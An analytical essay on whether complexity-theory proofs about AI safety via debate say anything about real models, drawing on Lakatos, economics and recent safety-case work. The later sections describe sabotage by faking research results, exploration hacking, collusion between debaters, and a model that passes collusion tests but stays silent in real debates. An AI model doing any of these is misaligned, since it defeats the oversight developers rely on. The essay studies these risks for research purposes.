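Niels Bohr's theory of the atom went through a similar sequence of models, but experiments tested it much sooner. Bohr planned to start by modelling hydrogen as one electron moving in a circle around a fixed nucleus, then to allow elliptical orbits and a moving nucleus, and then to go on to larger atoms. His first model, in 1913, gave the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits. Physicists already knew two series of these wavelengths. The model predicted others, and physicists found three of these in 1914, 1922 and 1924.

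One series of lines seemed to refute the model. Alfred Fowler had produced it in a tube of hydrogen and helium and attributed it to hydrogen, but Bohr's model did not allow hydrogen to emit these lines. Bohr answered that they came from helium atoms that had lost an electron, and predicted that they would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine, which they did. Fowler then pointed out that the wavelengths differed slightly from Bohr's prediction. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as stationary only to simplify the calculation. If the nucleus moves too, the electron's mass m has to be replaced by m/(1 + m/M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. This changes helium's frequencies relative to hydrogen's by about four parts in ten thousand, and Fowler conceded that Bohr was right.

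Lakatos concluded that the first versions of a theory may apply only to ideal cases that do not exist, and that "it may take decades of theoretical work to arrive at the first novel facts". He thought it cruel to demand that these versions face refutation.

His history is partly invented, as he admitted. In his account, Bohr planned from the start to include the electron's spin, but he says in a footnote that Bohr accepted the idea only in 1926. In another footnote, he gives Hans Reichenbach's rival explanation for Newton's delay. Reichenbach thought that Newton's results had disagreed with observation, and that he put the manuscript in a drawer for some twenty years until a French expedition measured the Earth more accurately. If so, Newton was waiting for data, and the example gives less support to theorists who work without data.

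### A similar plan for debate

We can read the 2018 debate paper as the start of a series like Newton's. The hard core of the series would be the looser version of the central claim, that under some workable rules and with a good enough judge, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The paper's discussion of biased judges fits this reading. Irving and colleagues argue from the PSPACE theorem that there is some threshold of judging ability above which, in practice, only the debaters' abilities limit debate. They leave open whether people are above it and, in case people are not, suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, giving better judges more weight, changing the instructions, training the judges, or finding out which questions people cannot judge reliably. These remedies all change the judging and keep the hard core intact, as Lakatos's negative heuristic requires. However, the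 theorem does not show how high the threshold is. The judge in the proof makes no errors, so the theorem does not rule out that only a perfect judge would meet it.

The paper does not state a hard core, but this is not a serious problem for the reconstruction, because Lakatos wrote that a hard core develops slowly, by trial and error.

The protective belt would be the assumptions about judges, debaters and questions that Irving and colleagues expected to change. They listed some under the heading "Removing oversimplifications" and others among their reasons to worry.

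| Simplification | Problem they raised | What they suggested |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can take in the whole question | The question might include a 10-gigapixel image or the whole internet | Let the debaters reveal small parts of it |
| A person judges every debate | People's time is expensive | Train a model to predict people's verdicts |
| The judge can follow the whole debate | A person might understand only three statements at a time | Let the judge check short stretches, which still gives PSPACE in theory |
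| The judge makes no errors | People favor arguments for what they already believe | Use several judges, better instructions or training |
| The debaters play optimally | No practical system can do so | Add randomness to the theory so that it covers nearly optimal play |
| The debaters have unlimited computing power | Limited debaters cannot work out everything their opponents know | Let each debater see the other's internal activity |
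| The process under debate is not random | A liar could choose the "random" events | None in general |

The last problem arises when a debate involves chance. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how an epidemic will develop, using a simulation in which chance decides who infects whom. Alice can choose the chance events so that every day looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely, just as no single toss looks suspicious in a report of a hundred heads in a row. Bob may be able to point to some total that grows implausibly, but Irving and colleagues doubted that such evidence always exists. The PSPACE theorem still applies if the question fixes all the random numbers in advance, but they thought real models probably could not learn to play that version.

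The positive heuristic would be to replace these simplifications one at a time, proving at each stage that the honest debater can still win with an amount of computation feasible for a real system. Later theorists worked on several of them. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limited the honest debater to polynomial time, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers judges who are consistently wrong about some questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes unlimited computing power for both debaters as a "too-strong assumption", and notes that relaxing it restricted the result to a more limited class of problems.

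The plan has also become more explicit. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposes in its research agenda to sketch arguments that a system is safe, look for gaps in them, and turn the gaps into well-defined problems for existing fields. The institute has also listed open problems, which include restoring counterarguments, and possibly cross-examination, to the 2025 protocol, which had dropped them.

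Cross-examination fits this story less well. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran into the problem it solves when dishonest debaters in their human experiments exploited ambiguous words. The NEXP theorem therefore responded to an anomaly, whereas Newton let the sun move in his model before any observation required it. This does not count against the theorem, but it means the best case for theory ahead of experiment rests on the PSPACE theorem and the work that removed its simplifications.

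### Comparing methods by the problems they can solve

Researchers have found the theorems useful even without predictions, for example to compare proposals that nobody can yet test at full strength. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, ranks methods of training and supervising AI systems by the complexity class they reach. A method reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, a polynomial-time human has a feedback strategy under which every optimal model answers correctly, even if the human can't check the answer.

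Hubinger soon revised the list, which then looked like this:

| Class | Problems in the class | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitation learning, in which the model copies a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Amplification, recursive reward modeling, market making |
| NEXP | "Yes" answers have exponentially long proofs | Debate with cross-examination |
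| R | Solvable by a program that always finishes, however long it takes | Amplification and market making with pointers |

In recursive reward modeling, people use AI assistants to help evaluate the next system. In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. A pointer is a short reference to a text that may be too long to write out.

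The ranking changed how debate compares with amplification, the method in which a person splits a question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. Irving and colleagues had matched both to PSPACE, and so had Hubinger's first list. In Hubinger's first proof for amplification, every subquestion contained a copy of the computer's whole memory, so the memory had to be small. In the revised proof, each subquestion is only about what one memory cell contains after a certain step. The questions and answers stay short even when the memory is exponentially large, so amplification reaches EXP. A designer could learn from this proof, without training anything, that how far a method reaches can depend as much on what people ask as on whether it uses two competing systems.

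A higher complexity class does not make a method better in practice. The methods at the top of the list allow pointers to texts that no computer could store, and every result assumes an optimal model. In the comments, one reader argued that no physical machine could behave optimally on such problems. Another replied that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum. For example, they said, a learning algorithm deserves more trust if someone has proved that it finds the best policy given unlimited data and computing power.

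### Why human judges may need two debaters

The theory has also ruled out a simpler design, one without a second debater. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time judge can settle by questioning a single all-powerful prover. The prover may lie, and no opponent points out its lies. Debate reaches the same class, so the second debater seems unnecessary.

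Shamir's proof depends on turning logic into algebra. "True" becomes 1, "false" becomes 0, "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The statement "x and not y" then becomes x(1 − y), which equals 1 if x is 1 and y is 0, and 0 for the other three combinations. But the expression also has values for other numbers, such as −12 when x is 3 and y is 5.

The judge uses these extra values to catch lies. The prover makes claims about polynomials, and the judge checks them at randomly chosen numbers, doing all the arithmetic modulo a large prime. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable can agree at no more than 10 points. If the judge picks from a million numbers, a false polynomial has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of agreeing with the true one at the chosen number.

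Suppose one step of the computation is a person's answer to the question "is this letter rude?" A computer stores the letter as a string of zeros and ones, and the person can answer for any real letter. The algebra also requires an answer for strings that aren't letters, such as one whose first digit is 3. A mathematician could define a value for such a string by extending the person's answers into a polynomial, but calculating that value generally requires the person's answer for every possible letter, which means 2ⁿ questions for letters of n bits.

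A proof relativizes if it still works when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever its answers are. The PSPACE proof for debate relativizes, because the judge only has to ask the oracle about cases that come up in the computation. Shamir's proof, which shows that a single prover can also reach PSPACE when there is no oracle, does not relativize. With a randomly chosen oracle, a single prover almost certainly cannot reach all of PSPACE, while two competing debaters still can.

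Irving has argued that proofs about supervising AI need to relativize, because we can ask people questions but cannot write their judgment as a formula. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes the UK AISI alignment team as requiring this of any interactive proof meant to be relevant to AI safety. The proof that two isolated provers can settle NEXP fails this requirement because it needs such a formula, while cross-examination between competing debaters meets it.

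A second debater can greatly reduce how much the judge has to read. Suppose a company has a million letters and wants to know whether the number of rude ones is odd. If a single prover misreports one letter, the answer changes, and the judge would have to read nearly all the letters to have a good chance of noticing. With two debaters, the halving game narrows the dispute to a single letter in 20 steps, and the judge reads that letter. *How to Avoid Debate* credits Barbara, Chiesa and Guan with proving the general result that no single-prover method relativizes for every computation.

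*How to Avoid Debate* then proves that one prover is enough in some important cases. One is when the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, if 70% of the letters are rude, removing the majority would require changing the verdict on 20% of the letters, so the judge can check a sample. In one of the paper's protocols, which assumes that a cheating prover has limited computing power, the number of questions to the oracle grows only as 1/ε.

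The proof is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because a prover could choose among several slightly different records to suit its argument. One protocol therefore requires the prover to first send checksums, short codes calculated from the record. The paper argues that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every one of their answers would mean little.

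These results weaken the argument that a human judge needs two debaters. They also show the theory at its most useful, because they identify the questions on which a second debater should matter, namely those where a few wrong answers can change the result.

### A precedent from economics

Economists have had a similar dispute about theorems that make no predictions. General equilibrium theory studies how the prices in all markets affect each other. In the 1950s, Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie proved that, under certain assumptions, there are prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once. The proofs don't show that real markets would reach those prices.

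The economist E. Roy Weintraub defended these proofs in Lakatos's terms in his 1985 book *General Equilibrium Analysis*, describing them as hardening the programme's hard core. Economists had long held a loose idea that markets coordinate people's separate choices, and the proofs made it precise enough to build on. On this view, predictions should come from applied work in the protective belt, not from the proofs themselves. Weintraub later argued that the programme as a whole was empirically progressive.

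Mark Blaug, a historian of economic thought, objected that the existence proofs had no empirical content. According to *Popper and Lakatos in Economic Methodology*, Blaug's 1980 book consistently argued that economists should try to refute their theories, and its case studies showed that they mostly had not. A contributor to the discussion at Quiggin's *Kieran Healy responds to my limited defence of existence theorems* (2003) makes a complaint they associate with Blaug, that if the real world still plainly violates the conditions for equilibrium, the people proving theorems about equilibrium might do more good by working on concrete problems.

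Salanti (1991), in *Roy Weintraub's Studies in Appraisal*, also found that general equilibrium theories clearly lack the extra empirical content that Lakatos required. But Salanti thought these theories were so fundamental to economics that methodologists had to find a special way to accommodate them.

Weintraub's defense carries over well to debate in one respect. The central claim of 2018 was informal, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how a later theorem made it precise. If people can judge every step of a computation, some debate protocols make lying take more computation than refuting a lie. Researchers can now argue about whether a task breaks down into such steps, instead of whether honesty has an advantage in general.

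The debate proofs also share the weakness of the economic proofs. A theorem that the honest debater has a winning strategy does not show that training will find that strategy, just as a proof that equilibrium prices exist does not show that markets will reach them.

Debate has an advantage over economics because its designers can sometimes make a theorem's assumptions true, whereas economists usually cannot rebuild a real market that violates them. Debate researchers can isolate copies of a model, or use the same model on both sides so that the debaters are equally able. But they cannot make people infallible or computing power unlimited.

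Weintraub's argument also depends on successful applied work, because it holds that predictions should come from the protective belt rather than the proofs. He was defending a theory that economists had been applying for decades, whereas debate has a much shorter experimental record. The precedent can therefore show that proofs without predictions may belong to a progressive programme, but it can't show that debate is one.

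### Were the theorists heading for predictions?

The main objection is that Newton and Bohr were working towards predictions all along. Newton's first model already described orbits that astronomers could measure, and Bohr's gave wavelengths. Lakatos thought they could ignore some of the evidence against their models, but he still required each new version to predict more than the last.

Lakatos illustrated this in 1968 with an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian blames the pull of an unseen planet, and astronomers build a bigger telescope to look for it. When they find nothing, the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, and they send a satellite to detect the cloud. Each suggestion protects Newton's laws but also gives astronomers something new to look for. But the step from PSPACE to NEXP gives an experimenter nothing to look for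 unless someone adds a bridging assumption.

Defenders of the proofs can cite Lakatos's remark that a research programme may take decades to produce its first novel facts. The remark is hard to reconcile with his rule that every version of a programme should add predictions, and he did not say how long a programme may go without any. Defenders of almost any theory could use the remark alone to excuse a lack of predictions.

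A better reply is that debate theory was also moving toward testable predictions. Irving and colleagues said their central claim needed testing and proposed measurements, such as asking judges for their opinion at several points in a debate. If each new statement still changes the judges' minds at the end, debate is not working. But this test comes from the design of the game, and researchers could have proposed it without the PSPACE theorem.

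Some other predictions do depend on the theory. Irving and colleagues compared how debate and amplification would choose the best of many vacation destinations when people can only compare two at a time. Debate needs only two statements, however many destinations there are. Basic amplification combines pairwise comparisons in a tree, which takes about 10 levels for 1,000 destinations and 20 for a million. If errors build up from level to level and models are good at finding the better destination, debate's advantage should grow with the number of destinations.

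The results on single provers suggest that a second debater should help most on questions where one wrong answer can change the result, such as whether the number of rude letters is odd. It should help less on robust questions, such as whether most of the letters are rude. An experimenter could test this by giving the same judges both kinds of question, first with one AI system and then with two.

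These predictions differ from what one would expect if debate only gave judges more information, so they are the kind of result Lakatos asked for. But they depend on bridging assumptions about how well real models debate and how people make mistakes. Whereas Bohr told experimenters which gases to put in the tube, the theorists presented their results as comparisons between ideal methods.

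## The case that the proofs say nothing about real models

Someone can accept every theorem about debate and still deny that any of them applies to the models people train. There are at least four reasons for this view, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

### No experiment can contradict a theorem

Experiments can't confirm or refute the debate theorems, just as they can't confirm or refute arithmetic. When a liter of water mixed with a liter of alcohol makes slightly less than two liters, we conclude that the volumes of different liquids don't simply add up, and we still accept that 1 + 1 = 2. Similarly, if a liar wins 900 debates out of 1,000, the assumptions about the debaters or the judge are wrong, but the PSPACE theorem is still true. If the honest debater won all 1,000, that wouldn't support the theorem either.

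Irving and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the complexity arguments "analogies only". They replaced the human judge with an algorithm to gain intuition, and left the question of whether debate works to experiments with practical systems and real judges.

A defender can reply that a theorem can refute an argument even if no observation can refute the theorem. Before 2018, a pessimist might have argued that a judge can never supervise answers beyond those it could check itself, so oversight must stop at NP. The theorem refutes this argument unless NP equals PSPACE. That removes one reason to expect debate to fail, but it is not evidence that debate will succeed.

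One commenter on Hubinger's catalogue of complexity results offered a better defense, which is that such proofs show how a method is supposed to outperform the person supervising it. By that standard, the commenter preferred the original debate proof to Hubinger's proofs about other methods, which work by simulating a computer one step at a time. The commenter did not expect any real system to work that way. The debate proof works by narrowing a disagreement, which is close to the reason one might expect debate to reward honesty in practice. But if the mechanism is what matters, the complexity class in the theorem matters much less, and a reader who has followed the prime-counting game has already learned most of what the theorem can teach about real debates.

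### Classes describe growth, and people have limits

A commenter on the same post objected that complexity classes describe how the resources a problem needs grow with its size, whereas people have fixed time and attention. In a SAT problem, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, such as "x is true or y is false". Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for SAT in general, but a person with a pencil can solve SAT problems with fewer than ten conditions. Multiplying a trillion numbers together is in P, but it would take a person more than 30,000 years at one multiplication a second, and a model's computing power is limited too.

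The objection extends beyond the example to every question that anyone will ever put to a judge. Suppose we cap the length of a question at a million characters. The number of possible questions is then finite, though huge, and a program could in principle store every answer in a table. Looking up an answer takes a bounded number of steps, so every problem with a cap on its length belongs to P. The commenter admitted that this is technically true of small SAT problems.

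Another commenter pointed out that printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem counts as an easy problem, because a program that already contains the proof can print it in a fixed time. Complexity theory provides no method for finding that program. The commenter also imagined asking an AI system to estimate the efficiency of a new wind turbine, which it does by inventing a clever algorithm and running it. In this example, the task never needed an astronomical amount of computing, but people had not yet written the program.

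If most of what AI systems can do for us is like the wind turbine, then P and PSPACE poorly describe the gap between a supervisor and a model. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) take much the same view in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, arguing that a model's advantage over us probably lies less in computation than in what it has learned about the world. They start from the thesis that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical machine. If so, no machine, however intelligent, is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (problems at least as hard as everything in NP), let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an NP-hard problem, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

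The best reply to the objection about growth is that some newer theorems give exact amounts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the judge has to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, or about 43 bits for a trillion gates. They also proved that if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, or about 30 for a question a billion bits long. In another of their protocols, the debaters take turns choosing a wire and work back from the circuit's output to a single input. The judge then reads one bit for each layer of gates, plus one. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, that is 1,001 bits, compared with 23 in the protocol where Bob names the faulty gate.

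These figures hold at each size, so the objection about limitless growth does not apply to them. But they cover only what the judge reads. Alice still has to write down the output of a trillion gates, and the theorem allows both debaters unlimited computing power. The number of bits also doesn't determine how long a person would need. Checking one gate takes a moment, but a yes-or-no judgment about whether a medical trial was well designed might take a week.

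### Debaters that nobody can build

The most carefully stated objection also comes from the comments on Hubinger's post. It covers debate, amplification, market making and recursive reward modeling together, and it has three premises:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, these methods would solve problems outside P.
3. The existing arguments that these methods are safe are about equilibrium play.

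If machines can only solve problems in P, and equilibrium play requires solving problems outside P, nobody can build a machine that plays the equilibrium strategy. If the safety arguments are about equilibrium play, then they do not establish that anything we could build with these methods would be safe.

The claim that machines cannot solve problems outside P is false if taken literally. Someone pointed out that ordinary computers can run algorithms for such problems, though the algorithms become hopelessly slow as the input grows. The response was that "can" meant "can in practice".

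A defender of the post instead argued that P in these proofs stands for whatever the human supervisor can do. Premise 1 then means that nobody can build a machine that solves problems its supervisor can't, which seems much less true. If we take P literally for both people and machines, so that people can solve everything in P and machines can solve nothing else, it follows, absurdly, that no machine could ever do anything people can't. The critic had searched the post for the word "analog", found it only in the comments, and so had read the proofs literally. Hubinger then described them as something like analogies that help us judge how powerful each method is in theory.

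The defender also thought behavior at the optimum was worth knowing about, as it is for learning algorithms. That comparison is slightly too favorable to debate. A convergence proof gives reason to expect that a learning algorithm will get closer to the optimum with more data and computing. The PSPACE theorem implies nothing about where training leads, and under cross-examination there may be no equilibrium for training to approach.

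Most of the argument was over premise 1, but the objection depends on premise 3. Both sides accepted that trained models will not play optimally, so the objection can start there without any complexity theory. It then depends on whether the safety arguments cover anything except optimal play. Hubinger agreed with the gist of the objection but did not think it was necessarily bad news. He replied that it meant researchers needed guarantees that hold away from equilibrium.

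Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras limited the honest debater to a feasible amount of work. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) went further with a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The guarantee therefore does not depend on the liar playing well or on the debaters having reached an equilibrium.

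In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption in a research paper, and everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice claims that two thirds of them do. If no more than half do, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds she counted, and has at least a one in four chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of finding a misreported one. He doesn't need to know Alice's strategy or do an enormous computation. If Alice claims instead that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and random picks would rarely find it. In that case, the rules let Bob win by objecting that her argument is too fragile.

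Each paper's correctness may depend on further claims, and those on others. If each claim depends on 99 more, there are about 9.5 billion claims five levels down. Bob's chance of following a false claim all the way down is at least (1/4)⁵, or one in 1,024, so several thousand repetitions will almost certainly expose the lie.

This answers the objection only for some questions. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) objected that the earlier theorem about efficient debaters leaves out computations that have no record short enough for a person to check. The result from Li and colleagues requires arguments that survive a few errors. A strategy that takes little computation to use may also be hard to find by training.

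Lechner and colleagues formalized that last worry. Their debaters face a series of questions, knowing a set of rules that includes the judge's but not which one the judge uses. After each debate they learn the verdict but never the right answer. Lechner and colleagues constructed cases in which debaters who play against each other cannot learn to answer correctly, whereas debaters who cooperate learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes. So the critic's objection holds even without its premise about P. Even if a machine could carry out the winning strategy, it might never learn that strategy by competing against an opponent.

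### A judge chosen to fit the problem

The PSPACE theorem lets us choose a different judge for each problem, because it says only that some polynomial-time algorithm makes debate work for that problem. One judge tests whether numbers are prime, and another scores games of Go. A lab supervising a model can only use the people it can hire as judges.

Part of this is easy to fix, because a single judge can serve for all of PSPACE if the question includes the program whose output is in dispute. The judge then only has to check one step of whatever program it receives. But somebody has to turn the question into a program, and Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, sees this as the obvious difficulty. He is a theoretical computer scientist whom OpenAI recruited in 2022, when debate was the direction its alignment team found most exciting. Theorems such as IP = PSPACE assume that there is a mathematical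 statement to verify, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice" as one. "Isn't that, like, 90% of the problem?" he asks, though he still hopes that the approach will lead somewhere. Nayebi makes a similar point about interactive proofs in general.

The usual reply is to treat human judgment as an oracle, as Li and colleagues do, so that nobody has to define formally what makes a letter rude or a study sound. The PSPACE theorem holds with any oracle added, so it holds whatever opinions the person has. But the theorists still choose the procedure that uses the person's judgments, such as the rule that a majority of papers settles the matter.

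It answers the objection that the judge is made up well, but does little to answer the objection that judges make mistakes, because the proofs define an oracle as always right. If people consistently misjudge some kind of study, even a perfect debate will reproduce their error. Nayebi lists the need for correct and unbiased human answers as one of debate's limitations.

Occasional errors by the judge can do much more harm in learning from debate than false answers do in ordinary online learning. In online learning, where an algorithm sees the right answer after each guess, k false answers cause roughly k extra mistakes, plus some smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues proved that for some problems, debaters who would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k when the judge gets k debates wrong. With d = 20 and k = 50, that is on the order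 of 1,000 mistakes. These problems were specially constructed, and nobody knows whether the questions we care about are like them.

Treating people as an oracle also limits what debate can do. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that only consults human judgment, and assumes nothing about how people judge, can do substantially better than theirs. A substantially better protocol would have to assume something about people, and that assumption could be wrong.

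### Does NEXP forbid anything that PSPACE allowed?

Lakatos's demand for new facts can be restated as a requirement that a new theory rule out some observation that the old one allowed.

Neither the PSPACE theorem nor the NEXP theorem implies anything about how trained models or people behave. Suppose a lab stages debates about coloring license plates and lets each debater question copies of the other. Both theorems would still hold if the liar won most of the debates, if the copies contradicted each other half the time, or if the judges saw a contradiction and ignored it.

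A computer search could come closest to contradicting the theorem. For a puzzle with only three license plates, a program could try every strategy for both debaters, and it might find that a liar could always win under the rules in the proof. But the researchers would then look for a bug in the program or a mistake in the proof, and they would learn nothing about language models either way.

Any experiment covers a finite number of questions, and every finite set of questions is in P. Even an experimenter with optimal debaters and a flawless judge therefore could not observe the difference between NP, PSPACE and NEXP. By Lakatos's strict standard, neither the step from NP to PSPACE nor the step from PSPACE to NEXP is theoretically progressive.

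Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced a rule allowing cross-examination because dishonest debaters kept winning by switching between two meanings of a word. Anyone who expects the rule to stop them is making a prediction that could fail, but that prediction came from watching people debate and does not need the NEXP theorem about cross-examination. It also concerns only the trick that the rule was meant to stop. Unless the rule's supporters also predict an improvement elsewhere, Lakatos would have called the rule ad hoc₁.

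### Content alone and content in combination

Showing that a theorem predicts nothing by itself is a weak objection to it. An astronomer can't use Newton's laws to predict where Mars will be without the masses and positions of the planets. To establish that the proofs are irrelevant to real models, a sceptic would have to show that they predict nothing even when combined with claims about models and judges.

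None of the four arguments shows that the proofs have no implications for real models. If we assume that trained debaters play optimally and that people judge as reliably as the algorithm in the proof, the PSPACE theorem implies that the honest debater will win every debate of the kind the proof describes. A single loss would refute that prediction. The arguments about limited resources, unbuildable debaters and real judges give us good reasons to think the assumptions are false. But the false predictions they give are still predictions about real models, and more modest assumptions might give true ones.

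A sceptic can reply that Newton's law of gravitation adds something to the astronomer's other assumptions because it could have been false. A theorem is necessarily true, so anything that follows from it together with an assumption about models already follows from the assumption alone. On this view, the theorem contributes no empirical content.

The argument is logically valid, though it applies equally to all the mathematics in physics. The theorem that a planet held by an inverse-square force moves in an ellipse has no empirical content either, but without it nobody would have known what Newton's law implied about Mars. An assumption about debaters may likewise have consequences that nobody can see until someone proves a theorem.

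Recent critics have generally not gone as far as the determined sceptic. *How to Avoid Debate*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, questions whether real debaters would be equally able and have the right incentives, and then offers theorems about a single prover. Lechner and colleagues responded to the neglect of learning by developing a theory of it. Nayebi defends theoretical work by arguing that nobody can yet run experiments on AI systems as generally capable as people. These critics object that the existing theorems start from the wrong assumptions. A sceptic who agrees can fairly ask defenders of debate to state which assumptions about models and judges they are relying on, and to show that the prediction they draw from those assumptions needs the theorem.

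## The case that the proofs are conditional guarantees with testable assumptions

A third view accepts the sceptic's demand for a list of assumptions and holds that this list is the main thing a theorem provides. On this view, the debate theorems are conditional guarantees that the honest debater can win if the judge, the debaters and the question meet certain conditions. Similarly, an engineer's calculation shows that a bridge will stand if the steel is as strong as labelled and the traffic stays below a certain weight. Inspectors test the steel and weigh the trucks to see whether those conditions hold, but nobody drives trucks over the bridge to check the arithmetic.

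Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's plans in similar terms in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They write that debate can succeed only if its central claim is true, and that finding out whether it is remains a major focus of current work. They concentrate on debate partly because its theory lets them study some problems before superhuman systems exist.

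### The debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this view. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet.

In the sketch, an AI company uses an AI agent to do AI research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

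The argument has four key claims, and proofs support only parts of two of them.

| Key claim | What a proof should show | What has to come from other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has produced nearly optimal play | Debaters who play this well exist and need only a feasible amount of computation | Further training brings little gain, and the debaters are not avoiding moves that would win |
| Nearly optimal play gives mostly right answers | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a complete examination of every argument | Judges make few errors in a consistent direction, and small errors do not change the answers |
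| The error rate stays low while the system is in use | Nothing | The company retrains the system correctly and often enough |
| A system with this error rate cannot do unacceptable harm | Nothing about debate | Sabotage would take more bad actions than the system is likely to get away with in one run |

The second claim shows how much a proof can establish. Debate is meant for cases where people cannot check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare it with an imaginary procedure, impractical to run, that works through every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each line of argument. A proof can show that debate gives the same answers as this procedure, but not that those answers are true. Some true conclusions may rest on experience with many examples and have no step-by-step argument. A false conclusion may also survive because a debater switches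 between two meanings of a word, since the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind does not include cross-examination.

The first claim has a similar gap. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that one of the debaters has a good strategy that takes a feasible amount of computation to use. But the proof constructs this strategy with an algorithm that has to consult the true answers, which would take exponential time, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, includes the problem of finding natural assumptions that would allow a faster construction.

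Training could also fail because of exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids certain winning moves so that training does not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, and they call it a major gap. Their argument also leaves blank the evidence that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong and that small errors do not change the answers. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument this way.

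Proofs can be wrong too. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The error came from how the earlier version defined stability, so an experiment testing that condition would have tested the wrong one.

In its summary of the sketch, UK AISI argues that combining debate with a guarantee against exploration hacking, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input would solve "outer alignment", meaning that training would reward what the developers actually want.

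### Seven assumptions and how to test them

The safety case covers one kind of system in one setting. Applying the debate theorems to real models more generally requires some or all of seven bridging assumptions, each of which suggests an experiment.

| Assumption | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges are accurate on the final small claim | Judges who see only that claim are nearly always right, whichever debater it favors | Judges often make errors that favor the liar |
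| The debaters are evenly matched | When two models swap sides, the honest side wins equally often | One model usually wins, whichever side it defends |
| The honest debater can find the flaw | Given an argument with a planted error, the debater picks out the faulty part at every level | The debater can tell that the argument is false but can only guess where the error is |
| Training reaches good play | If one debater stays fixed and its opponent gets more training, the opponent gains little | The opponent soon starts winning much more often |
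| Decompositions are stable | Changing the answers to a few sub-claims, however chosen, rarely changes the main answer | One or two changed answers often reverse the main answer |
| The debaters do not collude | A debater reports an error in its opponent's argument as often as it reports the same error elsewhere | The debater ignores errors that it reports in other settings |
| Copies under cross-examination are isolated | A copy gives the same answer whichever part of the argument is under attack | Copies adjust their answers to protect the part under attack |

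Judge accuracy is the easiest assumption to test, because experimenters can use questions with known answers. Errors in a consistent direction matter most, since random errors tend to average out over many training debates. UK AISI notes that people tend to share biases, so adding judges may not help. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Developers also have to test each kind of judge separately. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate made people more accurate but gave mixed results when language models were the judges.

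Even random errors can make a proof call for an impractical number of human judgments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces a protocol from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras for judges whose answers vary at random. The protocol settles a dispute by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers. The proof uses 192d² log 100 answers, where d is at least 150 unless the computation is unusually insensitive to changes in the answers. That comes to more than eight million human judgments on one small claim. Proofs often use far larger numbers than necessary, but this one does not show that a practical number would be enough.

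The test of training in the table comes from Buhl and colleagues, who suggest keeping one debater fixed while its opponent continues to train. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it had not been avoiding its best moves.

Collusion is harder to test. The zero-sum rules give the debaters no reason to cooperate, but the debaters are often copies of the same model, and training may leave them with a shared aim that outweighs winning. Buhl and colleagues worry about related cases, such as a model that imitates human judges and colludes with the system it is grading. A model that recognizes a collusion test could report every planted error and then stay silent about errors in real debates, so a good result is weaker evidence here than it is for judge accuracy.

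Developers have more control over isolation. Shah and colleagues describe questioning the opponent after erasing its memory of the debate, which engineers can do by controlling what text it receives. The remaining risk is that the question itself reveals which part of the argument is under attack.

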